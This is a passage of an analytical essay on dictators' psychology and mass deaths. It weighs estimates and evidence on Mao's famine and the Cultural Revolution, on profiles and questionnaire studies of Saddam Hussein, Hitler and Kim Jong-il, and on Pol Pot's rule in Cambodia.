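| Coale; Banister | about 27 million | censuses and death rates |
| Calot | 28 million | the same data |
| Ashton's team | 29.5 million | the same data |
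| Cao | 32.5 million | local histories |
| Yang | 36 million | party archives and earlier studies |
| Chang and Halliday | 38 million | official death rates |
| Dikötter | at least 45 million | Cao's figure, raised to match archive reports |

Sun's figure deserves little trust. He ignores the censuses, fertility surveys and death rates that the demographers used. His articles also appeared in party journals during an official campaign against "historical nihilism", the party's term for dwelling on its failures. Even a writer on Sun's side of the dispute noted that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census.

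The high estimates depend heavily on how many people would have died in a normal year. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers a four-year total by about 2.6 million. Dikötter assumes a rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low for such a poor country, where the rate had been about 25 per thousand just after the revolution. Using a rate of 15 would lower Dikötter's total by about 13 million.

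Nearly all of these people died of hunger and related illnesses, so their deaths belong in the category of famine caused by policy. Dikötter also estimates that officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Ó Gráda finds the evidence of this terror compelling but considers the number a weakly supported guess.

### Belief, ignorance and indifference

Utopian belief best explains the start of the Great Leap Forward. Mao thought that mass enthusiasm could replace machines and expertise, and in 1958 nearly every senior leader at least went along with him. Belief also helps explain why he took the harvest reports at face value, since they matched what he expected. But many believers lost faith when they saw conditions in the villages. Liu Shaoqi supported the Leap until he visited his home region in Hunan in the spring of 1961, and then became one of its fiercest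 critics.

Dikötter grants that ignorance explains some of the damage in the autumn of 1958, but insists that in most cases the party knew very well that it was starving people. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* he writes that Mao received many reports of the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. Ó Gráda instead sees "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", and thinks the leaders were slow to grasp the scale of the disaster. China had no Soviet-style secret police to tell them the truth. Yang also puts much of the blame on a system that let no bad news through. The writer Xujun Eberlein, in a review excerpted on the blog The Peking Duck, prefers Yang's account because she thinks Dikötter turns Mao into a caricature of a sadist. Scott admires Dikötter's book but finds it much more guarded than its title about what Mao did at each stage.

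Ignorance is a poor excuse for Mao after Lushan, because he had largely caused his own ignorance. He knew in April that 25 million people were short of food. In August he ruined the colleague who had spoken up, and everyone else learned to keep quiet. If Mao had cared a great deal about the 25 million, he would have wanted to know what had happened to them, but he seems to have lost interest until the Xinyang report arrived.

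Indifference is therefore part of the explanation, though Mao's concern over Yunnan shows that he was not completely indifferent. Wounded pride probably mattered more at Lushan. Mao had been moving towards Peng's view of the Leap for months but reversed course when the criticism came from someone else, a narcissistic reaction with fatal consequences. Sadism adds nothing to the explanation. Daniel Landau's *One man's wickedness* (2004) lists Mao among leaders with malignant narcissism, which it describes as including a "reckless indifference to the human consequences of decisions", and that phrase fits 1959 well.

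China's poverty made the government's mistakes deadlier. In one widely used dataset, China had the lowest income per head of any country covered in every year from 1952 to 1957. Ó Gráda calculates that harvest size and regional income account for about half of the variation in deaths between regions, and he thinks that a country twice as rich would have suffered much less. Bad weather also hurt some areas. But the state took 40% of a failing harvest, which poverty and drought did not force it to do.

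### Officials hoping for promotion

Some provinces took far more grain from peasants than others, although all had the same ruler and ideology. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen proposed an explanation in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), which compares provinces by their leaders' rank in the party's Central Committee. The committee had full members and, below them, alternate members without a vote.

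Alternates had a lot to gain from impressing Mao, because full membership brought much greater privileges and power. Full members had less to gain, because the next step was the Politburo, which had only about 20 members, mostly founders of the party or veterans of the Long March and the guerrilla wars, according to a passage quoted by Farley (2011) in *Displays of Loyalty*. Kung and Chen therefore expected alternates to squeeze the peasants harder. They found that in provinces run by alternates, the rate of excess procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per thousand. In a province of 30 million people, that would be about 33,000 more deaths a year. They reported that political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

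These figures are no longer safe to rely on. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the study, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, both in the reporting of its statistical models and in the calculation of its indicators. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the calculations.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compares officials who ranked just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. These men should have been similar in most respects except their rank, so a jump in procurement at the line would suggest that rank was the cause. Kung found a gap there three times as large as the one between alternates and full members in general. This is a better design, but China had fewer than 30 provinces, so very few officials can have been near the line.

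Other evidence supports a looser version of the idea. Li Jingquan, who ran Sichuan, joined the Politburo in May 1958, and over the next three years a larger share of people died in Sichuan than in almost any other province. Under the theory, he should have shown restraint because he had already reached the top. But his promotion showed other provincial leaders that zeal could get them promoted. Hitler's officials had similarly competed to guess what he wanted.

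This kind of ambition among officials helps to explain why some provinces suffered more than others, even if the officials were not unusually cruel. Comparing provinces can't show how much Mao mattered, because he ruled all of them. He decided what counted as loyalty, and after the Lushan conference honest reporting counted as disloyalty.

### The Cultural Revolution

In January 1962, Liu Shaoqi told a conference of some 7,000 officials that peasants in Hunan had called the disaster three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Mao made a limited self-criticism and left much of the daily running of the economy to Liu and Deng. Four years later he urged students to rebel against the party's own leaders. Dikötter sees the Cultural Revolution as Mao's revenge on colleagues who had opposed him over the Leap. Mao also feared, apparently sincerely, that China would follow the same course as the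 Soviet Union had after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, but that outcome would have threatened his own reputation too.

Red Guards beat and humiliated Liu in 1967. The party expelled him the following year, and he died in November 1969 in a makeshift prison in Kaifeng, without proper medical care. Red Guards also seized and repeatedly beat Peng Dehuai, who died in custody in 1974. The treatment of Liu and Peng is good evidence of Mao's vindictiveness, since both men had lost power years before they died and no longer threatened him.

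Unlike Stalin, Mao did not have his defeated colleagues shot. He had said in 1956 that heads do not grow back like chives once cut. Deng lost all his posts and went to work in a tractor factory, but Mao let him keep his party membership and brought him back in 1973. This restraint may have been calculation rather than mercy, and it did little to protect people outside the leadership. In August 1966 the party leadership forbade the police to intervene against the students, and Red Guards killed more than 1,700 people in Beijing within weeks. Many more died later, when soldiers and local militias restored order. *Utopians* (Evans, 2010) gives three million as the highest estimate of deaths for the whole Cultural Revolution.

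The Cultural Revolution is better evidence of Mao's malevolence than the famine, even though far fewer people died in it. His guilt for the famine lies mostly in refusing to listen to reports of starvation, whereas in the Cultural Revolution he chose the victims at the top himself and started the wider persecution.

### After September 1976

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three allies with whom she had led the party's radical wing. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful man in China. The party cleared the names of millions of people, and peasant families went back to farming their own plots. By 1984 the communes were gone. As in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953, the party stayed in power but abandoned much of the dead leader's policy within a few years.

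The policies that caused the famine ended while Mao was still alive, when he gave way in 1960 and 1961. Deng and many of his colleagues had been victims of the Cultural Revolution, which gave them a personal reason to prevent anything like it from happening again.

Deng is an instructive case because he served under Mao and then took his place. In 1957 he directed a purge that branded about 550,000 people rightists, and at Shanghai in 1959 he called for bloody cuts. As leader he dismantled the system that had produced the famine, but he protected the party's version of the past. Garnaut reports that the Central Committee's 1981 verdict on Mao's rule described the famine years only as a time of serious difficulties and major setbacks. Officials summed up Mao as 70% right and 30% wrong. In June 1989 Deng sent the army into Beijing against unarmed protesters, and the soldiers killed hundreds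 of people at least.

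## Saddam Hussein and the questionnaire studies of dictators

In 2003 American troops captured Saddam Hussein's papers and thousands of recordings of him talking to his ministers, whereas the Chinese Communist Party keeps most of Mao's papers closed. By then psychiatrists and psychologists had been assessing Saddam from a distance for more than a decade. A few years later, two of them had Iraqis fill in a personality questionnaire about him. Researchers can therefore compare more kinds of measurement for Saddam than for any other dictator.

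Saddam was president of Iraq from 1979 to 2003 and its dominant figure for some years before that. He invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. Human Rights Watch estimates that his forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, some with poison gas and many more by shooting them after clearing their villages.

### A profile for Congress

Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had spent two decades profiling foreign leaders for the CIA, began studying Saddam as soon as Iraq invaded Kuwait. In December 1990, with war approaching, he presented his conclusions to the House Armed Services Committee. In *Explaining Saddam*, Post (1990) rejected the popular label "madman of the Middle East" as inaccurate and dangerous, because it implied that Saddam was unpredictable. He found no evidence of a psychotic disorder, in which a person loses touch with reality, and described Saddam as a "judicious political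 calculator" who was patient and rarely impulsive.

Post diagnosed Saddam with malignant narcissism, which he defined as messianic ambition, absence of conscience, unconstrained aggression and a paranoid outlook. Kernberg's older definition included sadism. Post left it out and wrote that Saddam used aggression "instrumentally", so in this account Saddam killed people because it was useful to him, whether or not he liked it.

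Some of Post's evidence is solid. In 1968 Saddam's Baath Party took power with the help of a military intelligence chief, Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayef. Within two weeks Saddam had Nayef arrested and exiled, and he later had him assassinated. This is evidence that Saddam was ruthless before he held supreme power. In 1979, as one of his first acts as president, he had 21 senior officials executed. Film survives of the party meeting where he had the accused led out one by one.

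Post's most gruesome story is less well supported. He told the committee that in 1982, when Saddam asked his ministers for frank advice, the health minister suggested that he step down temporarily to end the war with Iran. Saddam had him arrested. When the minister's wife pleaded for his return, Saddam sent her the body in pieces. Post wrote "reportedly" in telling the story, and the regime said it executed the minister over a scandal involving deadly imported medicine.

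Post later put more weight on Saddam's childhood. He told The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, that Saddam was probably the most traumatised leader he had ever looked at, because his mother had tried to abort him and his stepfather had abused him. In Post's 1990 testimony, Saddam simply leaves home at ten because his family will not send him to school. According to History News Network, Post thought that most people with such a childhood would become insecure, ineffective adults and that a minority would become malignant narcissists. This does little to explain why Saddam became a tyrant, since it allows for both outcomes.

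The testimony also included forecasts, which are a better test than the diagnosis because Post made them before the war. He expected Saddam to put survival first and to reverse course if he faced overwhelming force and could keep his power and dignity. Saddam let the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991 pass, endured more than five weeks of bombing, and pulled out of Kuwait only after the ground attack had begun. Post had attached enough conditions that this doesn't quite refute him, but Woods and Stout (2010), in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions*, note that even analysts who judged Saddam a calculator were surprised by some of his decisions. Post did better in predicting that Saddam would not "go down to the last flaming bunker", since in 2003 Saddam went into hiding and American soldiers captured him alive.

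Immelman (2003), in *Psychological Profile of Saddam Hussein*, made the same diagnosis as Post, with nearly the same four components, in the month the United States invaded Iraq. Their agreement adds little, since both men used the same concept and were assessing a ruler whose crimes were already notorious. Post also edited *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), in which several specialists applied their own methods to Saddam and to Bill Clinton. FindLaw's *A Review of The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* warned that such profiles can mislead, noting that after 1991 Saddam had skilfully rebuilt Iraq's position in the region, so that by 2003 much of the Middle East took his side against the United States.

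### Three dictators and one questionnaire

Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal, psychologists at the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, wanted a more standardised assessment than one expert's opinion. They used the informant version of the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, a list of 225 statements that a rater marks on a four-point scale from strongly false to strongly true. The answers are scored on scales for official psychiatric diagnoses, 14 of them for personality disorders. The results are T scores, so the average for ordinary Americans is 50. About one person in 40 would score 70 or more, which may indicate a disorder.

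Coolidge tried the method on his late grandmother before using it on dictators. Three of her daughters, all in their seventies, filled in the inventory ten years after her death, and their answers correlated at .56.

For their study of Hitler, Coolidge and colleagues wrote to 19 academics who had published on him and studied him for at least ten years. Eight replied and five completed the inventory. One who declined felt that he was guessing at too many of the answers. The psychologists asked the five to describe Hitler between 1907, when he was 18, and 1933, when he became chancellor, so that the ratings would not reflect his later drug use or the effects of being a dictator.

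Eleven Iraqis rated Saddam, but it is unclear how well they knew him. Coolidge and Segal's 2007 article in *Military Psychology* described them as adults who had lived under his influence for a median of 24 years. Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, say that the same people "knew Hussein intimately" for a median of 24 years. Very few of the millions of Iraqis who lived under his influence knew him intimately. The earlier wording fits the figure better, because Saddam was president for 24 years.

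The only rater for Kim Jong-il, who ruled North Korea from 1994, was a South Korean psychiatrist who had published on the politics of both Koreas. The psychologists found this person through a geneticist they knew and offered $100 and anonymity.

| | Hitler | Saddam | Kim Jong-il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 historians and academics | 11 Iraqis | 1 psychiatrist |
| Sadistic | 75.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
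| Paranoid | 78.4 | 79.3 | 77.8 |
| Antisocial | 77.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
| Schizoid (detached from people) | 67.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Schizotypal (odd beliefs and behaviour) | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.2 |
| Dependent (clinging, submissive) | 55.0 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| Psychotic thinking | 73.0 | 89.9 | 78.3 |

Of the 14 personality-disorder scales, all three men scored highest on those in the first six rows, which Coolidge and Segal call the "big six".

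The raters agreed with one another moderately well. The figure usually quoted for Hitler, .72, is the typical correlation between two raters across all 38 scales of the inventory, including scales for memory problems and language. The figure for Saddam, .57, covers only the 14 personality-disorder scales. On those 14, the figure for Hitler was .55, so agreement was about the same in both groups, and no higher than among three elderly sisters who described their mother.

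Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. One of the five experts rated Hitler's psychotic thinking at a normal 53 and thought his most prominent disorder was schizoid, at 85. If that expert had been the only rater, the study would have portrayed a cold loner who was in touch with reality. Kim's scores come from a single psychiatrist, and Coolidge and Segal warn that they do not know how biased that psychiatrist was.

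The "sadistic" scale follows a diagnosis that American psychiatrists listed provisionally in 1987 and later dropped. A person had to meet four of its eight criteria, which included using violence to dominate, humiliating people in front of others and frightening people to get one's way. Only one criterion involved taking pleasure in suffering. Post's calculating Saddam, who used terror as a tool, would therefore score very high without enjoying anyone's pain. The scores of 81 are some evidence of cruelty, but they do not show pleasure in suffering.

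### What the correlations show

Coolidge and Segal report that Saddam's profile correlates with Hitler's at .79 and that Kim's correlates at .76 with each of the others. These are rank-order correlations. For each man, the psychologists put the 14 scales in order from highest to lowest and then measured how far the orders differ. If d is the difference between a scale's position in one list and its position in the other, then

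ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of scales. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. For Hitler and Saddam, the squared differences add up to 94, so ρ = 1 − 564/2,730, or .79.

The correlation between two profiles measures how similar their shapes are and ignores how high the scores are. An accountant who is slightly vain, slightly suspicious and rather blunt might score 57 on a few scales and 45 on the rest. If the higher scores fell on the right scales, the accountant's profile would correlate with Hitler's at .79 or higher, even though every score was in the normal range. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that two people are equally disturbed, let alone equally dangerous.

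The published scores also show that the correlations of .79 and .76 mostly reflect a single finding, that the raters scored all three men highest on the same six scales. Given that overlap, the profiles would correlate at about .74 on average even if the order within the top six and within the other eight were random. Among the other eight scales, the correlation is close to zero for every pair.

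Coolidge and Segal found that Kim's order within the top six resembled Saddam's (.67) much more than Hitler's (.20), and they take this as a sign that Kim was more like Saddam. But two random orderings of six things will match about as well as Kim's and Saddam's nearly one time in ten, and by the same calculation Saddam's order is as close to Hitler's as to Kim's.

The agreement on the top six is not due to chance, but it may not be evidence about personality. The paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic and sadistic scales describe what almost everyone knows about a dictator: he suspects plots, breaks the law, puts up his portrait across the country and has people tortured. Most of the remaining scales describe people who are timid, clinging, gloomy or theatrical. Someone who knew only that a ruler was a murderous tyrant would probably divide the scales the same way.

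### Raters who knew the ending

All the raters knew what these men had done in power, and Coolidge and colleagues doubted that anyone could describe Hitler before 1933 without thinking of what came after. Their doubt seems justified. A sadism score of 76 would put the Hitler of 1907 to 1933 above more than 99% of people, but the credible accounts of his youth don't describe him hurting anyone, and the strongest early evidence of callousness, the Potempa telegram, dates from the end of the period. Two of the five raters also suspected that he was homosexual, so some of the wartime legend had got into the ratings.

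Condemnation also seems to have raised scores that have nothing to do with tyranny. All 42 personality-disorder scores, 14 for each man, are above average. The Iraqis gave Saddam 67.5 for dependent personality disorder, higher than about 96% of Americans would score, even though the disorder involves needing constant reassurance and letting others make decisions. The most likely explanation is that people who hate a man tend to agree with bad statements about him in general. Cultural differences may also have contributed, since the averages come from Americans.

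The psychotic-thinking scores are the hardest to believe. Saddam's score of 89.9 is four standard deviations above the mean, a level that fewer than one person in 20,000 would reach if scores followed a bell curve. The scale covers hallucinations, delusions, extreme paranoia and the belief that unrelated events refer to oneself. Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that schizophrenia usually makes it hard to hold down a job. They reply that some people with paranoid schizophrenia function well at work, and that the cult leaders Charles Manson and Jim Jones had great influence over others. Neither man, however, ran a state for decades. Coolidge and Segal also suggest that Kim's title of "Dear Father" borders on the delusional, though a title in state propaganda need not reflect what its holder believes.

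A simpler explanation is that the same answers mean something different for a head of state. Someone who thinks that the evening news is about him and that foreign spies want him dead is usually ill, but in Saddam's case both beliefs were often correct. Post, too, thought him paranoid but added that he saw enemies all around him "not without reason".

A fair test of the method would have included rulers who did little harm, rated with the same questionnaire by similarly knowledgeable people. Neither the Hitler study nor the later two included any. Researchers have since had experts rate living politicians, though with other questionnaires. Coolidge and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by the psychologist John Mayer, who checked Hitler, Stalin and Saddam against Churchill, Eisenhower and George H. W. Bush on a list of signs of a dangerous leader. The dictators met far more of the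 criteria, but these included murdering rivals, committing genocide and keeping a secret police. People meet such criteria only after they have done terrible things, so the list could not have picked out Saddam in 1965.

Coolidge and colleagues propose checking for rater bias by having Nazi sympathisers fill in the questionnaire. If admirers of Hitler also gave him high scores, the raters' disapproval could not be the reason. Nobody seems to have tried this. Without it, the three studies mainly show that people who know about a dictator's crimes describe him consistently, and they add little to the case that the crimes came from his personality.

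### The tapes

The recordings are much better evidence, because they let historians hear Saddam himself. According to Woods, Palkki and Stout in *The Saddam Tapes*, he probably made them partly to keep track of the decisions he and his staff made, which ranged from grand strategy to the collars on Republican Guard uniforms, and partly because he wanted a record of his greatness. After a confusing series of phone calls with his commanders in January 1981, he ordered his staff to record all telephone conversations.

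The collection of recordings from Saddam's regime is huge but mostly closed to outside scholars. Brill (2024), in *On the Record with Saddam*, writes that researchers working for the Pentagon reviewed summaries of some 7,000 recordings and chose 900, nearly 2,000 hours, for translation. Outside scholars have had access to only about 200 hours. The archive holding those closed in 2015, and the Hoover Institution reopened it in October 2024. Even the open part is far larger than what exists for the other dictators. Brill writes in *Reintroducing the Saddam Hussein Regime Collection of the Conflict Records Research Center* that scholars have eleven minutes of Hitler speaking in private and none of Stalin.

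Saddam seldom raises his voice on the tapes. The journalist Steve Coll, who sued the Pentagon to get many of the recordings, thinks Americans were wrong to dismiss Saddam as a cartoon dictator. In *Humanizing, Not Sanitizing, Saddam*, an interview with Young (2024), Coll described a man with a sense of humour who was shrewd about power but trapped in antisemitism and conspiracy theories, and who could sound "brilliant one moment and lunatical the next". In early 1990 Saddam joked to colleagues that he would be thankful, not upset, if the Americans gave Iraq nuclear bombs, as a loan or a gift, to balance Israel's.

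The tapes support Post's view that Saddam was paranoid but not psychotic. After Islamist militants bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, one of the suspects fled to Baghdad. Saddam and his advisers were puzzled. They speculated that Zionists had carried out the attack but conceded that Islamists might have done it. Saddam's first guess was a conspiracy theory, but a man with a fixed delusion probably would not have considered another explanation.

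The evidence for Post's claim that frightened flatterers surrounded Saddam is more mixed. Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?* describes a 1986 meeting at which senior party members argued quite freely about whether to open talks with the Muslim Brotherhood. The atmosphere was worse after the war over Kuwait. Saddam convinced himself that he had won, because he was still in power and President Bush had lost the 1992 election. Woods and Stout report that in 1994 he gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had beaten them, and told them to find and correct the lies. Officers who had seen the defeat learned to describe it as he did. He went into the 2003 war with a badly mistaken idea of what the American army could do.

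Saddam's unusual pride also harmed him badly. In the summer of 1991 he secretly had his banned weapons destroyed because, in Coll's account, he could not bear to let foreign inspectors do it in public and thought any sign of weakness would invite attack. His officials kept no records and went on lying about the past, so they had little credibility when they said the weapons were gone. Twelve years later this contributed to his overthrow, and eventually to his execution.

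The recordings have gaps where they matter most for judging Saddam's cruelty. The regime tried to destroy its files on the ethnic cleansing of the Kurdish north, and a few weeks before the 2003 invasion a bonfire of them burned in Kirkuk for nearly 24 hours. The published transcripts are a selection of passages about national security. Saddam's ministers probably assumed that he was recording them, and he could stop the tape at any time. When one meeting turned to people missing since the 1991 war, he told his staff to "turn off the recording" before he went on.

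### Public words and private words

Analysts assessing a living dictator usually have only speeches and interviews. Shaw (2003), in *Saddam Hussein*, for example, profiled Saddam from his public statements during the 1990 crisis. One objection to this method is that politicians lie. The political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh used the tapes to test this, comparing 330,000 words that Saddam spoke in public about international affairs between 1977 and 2000 with 58,000 words from private conversations.

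Dyson and Raleigh's software counted particular kinds of words. It classed verbs for other countries' actions as hostile or cooperative, and the balance between them measured how threatening Saddam thought the world was. A similar count of verbs for Iraq's own actions measured how aggressive he thought he should be. The software also measured how much control he believed he had over events and how nuanced his thinking was. Words like "possibility" counted as nuanced, and words like "absolutely" as the opposite. Dyson and Raleigh compared his scores with those of 110 other world leaders.

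In both public and private, Saddam saw a very hostile world and described his own side as far more aggressive than the average leader described his. Across four measures and four topics (world affairs in general, the United States, Iran and Israel), his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average in 13 of 16 comparisons. The main difference was that he thought in subtler terms in private. Dyson and Raleigh conclude that public speech is a fair guide to private belief, at least for him.

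The largest gap, however, concerned his intentions towards the United States, his most powerful enemy. When he talked about Iraq's conduct towards it, his score for aggression was about one standard deviation worse than the average leader's in public and four and a half worse in private. The private sample on that subject was only about 7,000 words, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but he would have had an obvious reason to hide aggressive intentions in public.

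None of these measures assesses callousness or pleasure in cruelty. A frightened but decent leader of a small country with dangerous neighbours might also describe the world as hostile. The comparison supports using a dictator's speeches to learn what he thinks of his enemies, but it does not show whether anyone could have detected his lack of conscience from those speeches.

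## Pol Pot, a mass killer described as gentle

Pol Pot led Cambodia's communists, the Khmer Rouge, and ruled the country from April 1975 to January 1979. Most people who met him liked him, and no early warning about him like Lenin's about Stalin has come to light. Althaus and Baumann include him among the dictators who "clearly exhibited" malevolent traits, but they only name him and give no details.

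### The teacher

Pol Pot grew up as Saloth Sar, the son of a farmer who owned about 50 acres of rice fields, ten times the local average. Philip Short, a former BBC correspondent, interviewed surviving Khmer Rouge leaders at length for his biography, *Pol Pot* (2004). In a talk reported by UCLA, Short said that friends from Saloth Sar's student days in Paris remembered him as a likeable, retiring young man who enjoyed dancing and red wine.

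Back in Phnom Penh in the 1950s, Saloth Sar taught history and French literature at a private school. One pupil, the novelist Soth Polin, recalled that he had a gentle, musical voice and talked about poetry without notes, his eyes half closed. Another young man felt after one meeting that they could easily become lifelong friends. These memories deserve some trust, because hindsight would have prompted people to remember something sinister.

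But the pupils knew only part of his life. He was helping to run an underground party and carrying messages between it and the legal left. He rented a bare hut in a swampy slum, and drove a black Citroën while courting a society beauty. He later boasted that the police of Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's ruler until 1970, knew who he was but not what he was.

Pol Pot's secrecy after he had won is more telling evidence of a manipulative character than his earlier hiding. The earlier hiding does not show such a character, since the police beat and jailed the opposition and every member of the underground had to hide. According to Short, probably fewer than 200 Cambodians knew of his position when Phnom Penh fell. When he became prime minister in 1976, under the new name Pol Pot, the regime gave him a false past as a rubber plantation worker. His brothers, who were working as peasants, learned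 from a photograph who ruled them. That September the regime announced that he had resigned because of ill health. Le Duan, the Vietnamese communist leader, believed it and told the Soviet ambassador that Pol Pot had lost power. Pol Pot was still in power and was purging anyone he suspected of sympathy with Vietnam.

### How people died, 1975–1979

Khmer Rouge soldiers entered Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and within hours ordered the entire population, between two and three million people, to leave on foot. Philip Short estimates that 20,000 died in the first week. A former soldier told him that the soldiers had killed old people who could not walk. In May the leaders met for ten days and decided to introduce full communism at once. They abolished money, markets and law courts, and never let the townspeople return.

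Nearly everyone now grew rice or dug canals without pay. The party demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, and local officials who feared punishment falsely reported that they had produced it. The state then took its share based on these reports, as China's had in 1959, and left perhaps 40% of the rural population on starvation rations. Short finds that Cambodia exported very little rice, though many writers have blamed the hunger on exports to China instead.

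The leadership made the hunger worse by banning foraging, on the grounds that some people would end up with more than others. Villagers watched fallen fruit rot because they were not allowed to pick it up. Pol Pot received weekly reports from the regions and at the end of 1976 told a closed party meeting that three-quarters of the communes were seriously short of food. He blamed weak revolutionary spirit and hidden enemies. Mao had also blamed enemies for starvation, but unlike Pol Pot, he then retreated from the policies that caused it.

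The purges began among the party's own members. In 1976 the security police turned a secondary school in Phnom Penh into a prison called S-21, where interrogators tortured people until they named accomplices and confessed to spying for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam. About 400 people entered in the first half of that year, and by the spring of 1977 about a thousand were arriving each month. Between 15,000 and 20,000 people died there. One was John Dewhirst, a British yachtsman whose confession described a CIA college in Loughborough disguised as the council's highways office.

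Pol Pot decided on the most important arrests himself, and he knew the confessions were unreliable. When prisoners denounced his former cook eight times, he told the police to ignore it, because if she was a traitor then everyone was. Short concludes that the S-21 prison existed to supply proof for purges the leaders had already decided on.

Outside the capital, village and district officials killed people with little supervision. Pol Pot said on the radio that between 1% and 2% of the population were irredeemably hostile and that the party must treat them as enemies. In a country of about seven million, that meant 70,000 to 140,000 people. In 1978, as the fighting with Vietnam worsened, the leadership purged its own Eastern Zone, along the border, and killed tens of thousands more.

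Short puts the death toll at 1.5 million, or 21% of the population. The historian David Chandler, who wrote the first biography of Pol Pot, puts it at perhaps 1.7 million in *A small, muddled, erratic, frightened man* (1997), a portrait for the Phnom Penh Post. More than 1.3 million of the dead were ethnic Khmers, the country's majority.

The number of victims the regime killed outright is much less certain. Short said at UCLA that it was about 200,000. This looks too low, because his own book attributes only about a million of the 1.5 million deaths to malnutrition and its effects. Demographers working for the tribunal that later tried the surviving leaders estimated about 800,000 violent deaths. Even Short's figure is nearly 3% of Cambodia's population, while the executions of Stalin's Great Terror killed less than half a percent of the Soviet population. Famine killed at least a further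 10% of Cambodians, a far larger share than China's famine killed there.

### Which traits the evidence supports

The case for Machiavellianism is strong. Khieu Samphan, the regime's head of state, said that Pol Pot decided alone from 1976 onwards. He would listen patiently to everyone, make up his mind in private, then call a meeting and sum it up so that the others seemed to have reached his conclusion themselves. Provincial officials came to the capital expecting to train as ambassadors and went to S-21 instead. Ieng Sary, the foreign minister and Pol Pot's brother-in-law, recalled that Pol Pot would smile his "unruffled smile" at people before they went to their deaths.

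Samphan and Sary had good reason to describe a lone, inscrutable ruler, since they had belonged to the same leadership and feared prosecution. *Barbaric crimes of a mystical communism seen through its own eyes* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of Short's biography, counts the book's reliance on recent reminiscences as both a strength and a weakness. But the evidence for the false biography and the invented resignation does not depend on these men's word.

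There is also good evidence of callousness, some of the best from long after he lost power. In 1994 he ordered the execution of three young Western backpackers whom his guerrillas had captured on a train, because negotiations over them had produced nothing useful. In June 1997 he decided that Son Sen, his former defence minister, was a traitor. His troops shot Son Sen, his wife and 13 relatives and aides, including a five-year-old grandchild. Pol Pot later said he had meant only the couple to die. A few months after the killings he told the American journalist Nate Thayer, "My conscience is clear."

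The Khmer Rouge had given up communism by the time of these killings, so its doctrine of 1975 cannot explain them. But they came after three decades of war and purges, which could have hardened a man who was not callous to begin with.

The signs of narcissism are mixed. Chandler writes that Pol Pot had a "gigantic sense of self-importance", and the party announced in a document that the whole world admired his revolution. At the pagoda meeting in 1975, the other leaders slept on the veranda, while he had a bed put on the dais where the statues of the Buddha normally stood. But he became prime minister reluctantly, after the party had first chosen Son Sen, and he stayed hidden when most dictators would have put up posters of themselves. The regime began having prisoners at S-21 paint his portrait and make busts of him only towards the end of its rule. He seems to have been grandiose about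 the revolution and the nation at least as much as about himself.

There is no evidence that Pol Pot was sadistic. He never visited S-21, and neither biographer reports a witness who saw him enjoy anyone's pain. Officials in the provinces reported appalling cruelty in telegrams to Son Sen, and Short sees no reason to think that Pol Pot approved, although he did nothing to stop it. Short suspects that he took pride in ruthlessness behind the smile, but that is an inference. Pol Pot was not impulsive either. He probably counts as malevolent by the 2020 definition because of his deceit and callousness, but he does not belong in an argument about rulers who delight in torture.

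### Doctrine, war and fear

Many of the decisions were collective, and people of very different temperaments supported them. In *Epitaph for the Khmer Rouge*, Chandler describes the regime as recognisably communist in its organisation, social aims and central planning, and finds no master plan for extermination like the Nazis'. The party took familiar communist policies further than anyone else had, against the advice of its Chinese patrons. Pol Pot was not the only leader who blamed failure on enemy agents. When Ieng Sary's wife, the minister of social affairs, toured the north-west in 1976 and found homeless, sick people at forced labour, she concluded that such agents must have infiltrated the party.

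These choices did not follow from doctrine alone, though. Hou Yuon, a veteran communist, told the party's second-in-command, Nuon Chea, that driving everyone out of the towns was neither normal nor reasonable. Hou Yuon soon lost his influence and did not survive the regime.

The earlier war made extreme measures easier. American aircraft dropped more than 500,000 tons of bombs on Cambodia, and after five years of civil war the Khmer Rouge took power with an army of young peasants who distrusted the cities. But the United States bombed Laos even more heavily, and the communists who took over there in 1975 killed a far smaller share of the population. Short also blames the fatalism of Theravada Buddhism, which he thinks insulated the killers from guilt. That explains little, because Thailand and Burma have the same religion and nothing comparable happened there.

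Fear of Vietnam explains more about the purges. Cambodia had lost territory to its larger neighbour over several centuries, and Vietnamese communists had founded the Cambodian party. Pol Pot's suspicion was partly justified. The Vietnamese leader Le Duan was delighted when he believed that Pol Pot had fallen, and he called Nuon Chea "our man". But Vietnam's leaders decided to overthrow Pol Pot only in early 1978, after his troops had twice crossed the border and massacred villagers. The invasion he feared began that December and drove him from Phnom Penh within two weeks.

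Pol Pot's own suspicion led him to direct this fear at his colleagues. After an unexplained explosion in Siem Reap in February 1976 and a grenade near the royal palace in April, he linked opposition at home to Vietnam and arrested one veteran after another. Ieng Sary later said there had been no coup attempts and the incidents were a pretext. If so, Pol Pot was more calculating than paranoid, although he may have exaggerated a threat he partly believed in. A less suspicious leader would probably still have carried out the evacuation and caused much of the famine, but might well have spared many of the party members who died at S-21.

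### What a calm manner can show

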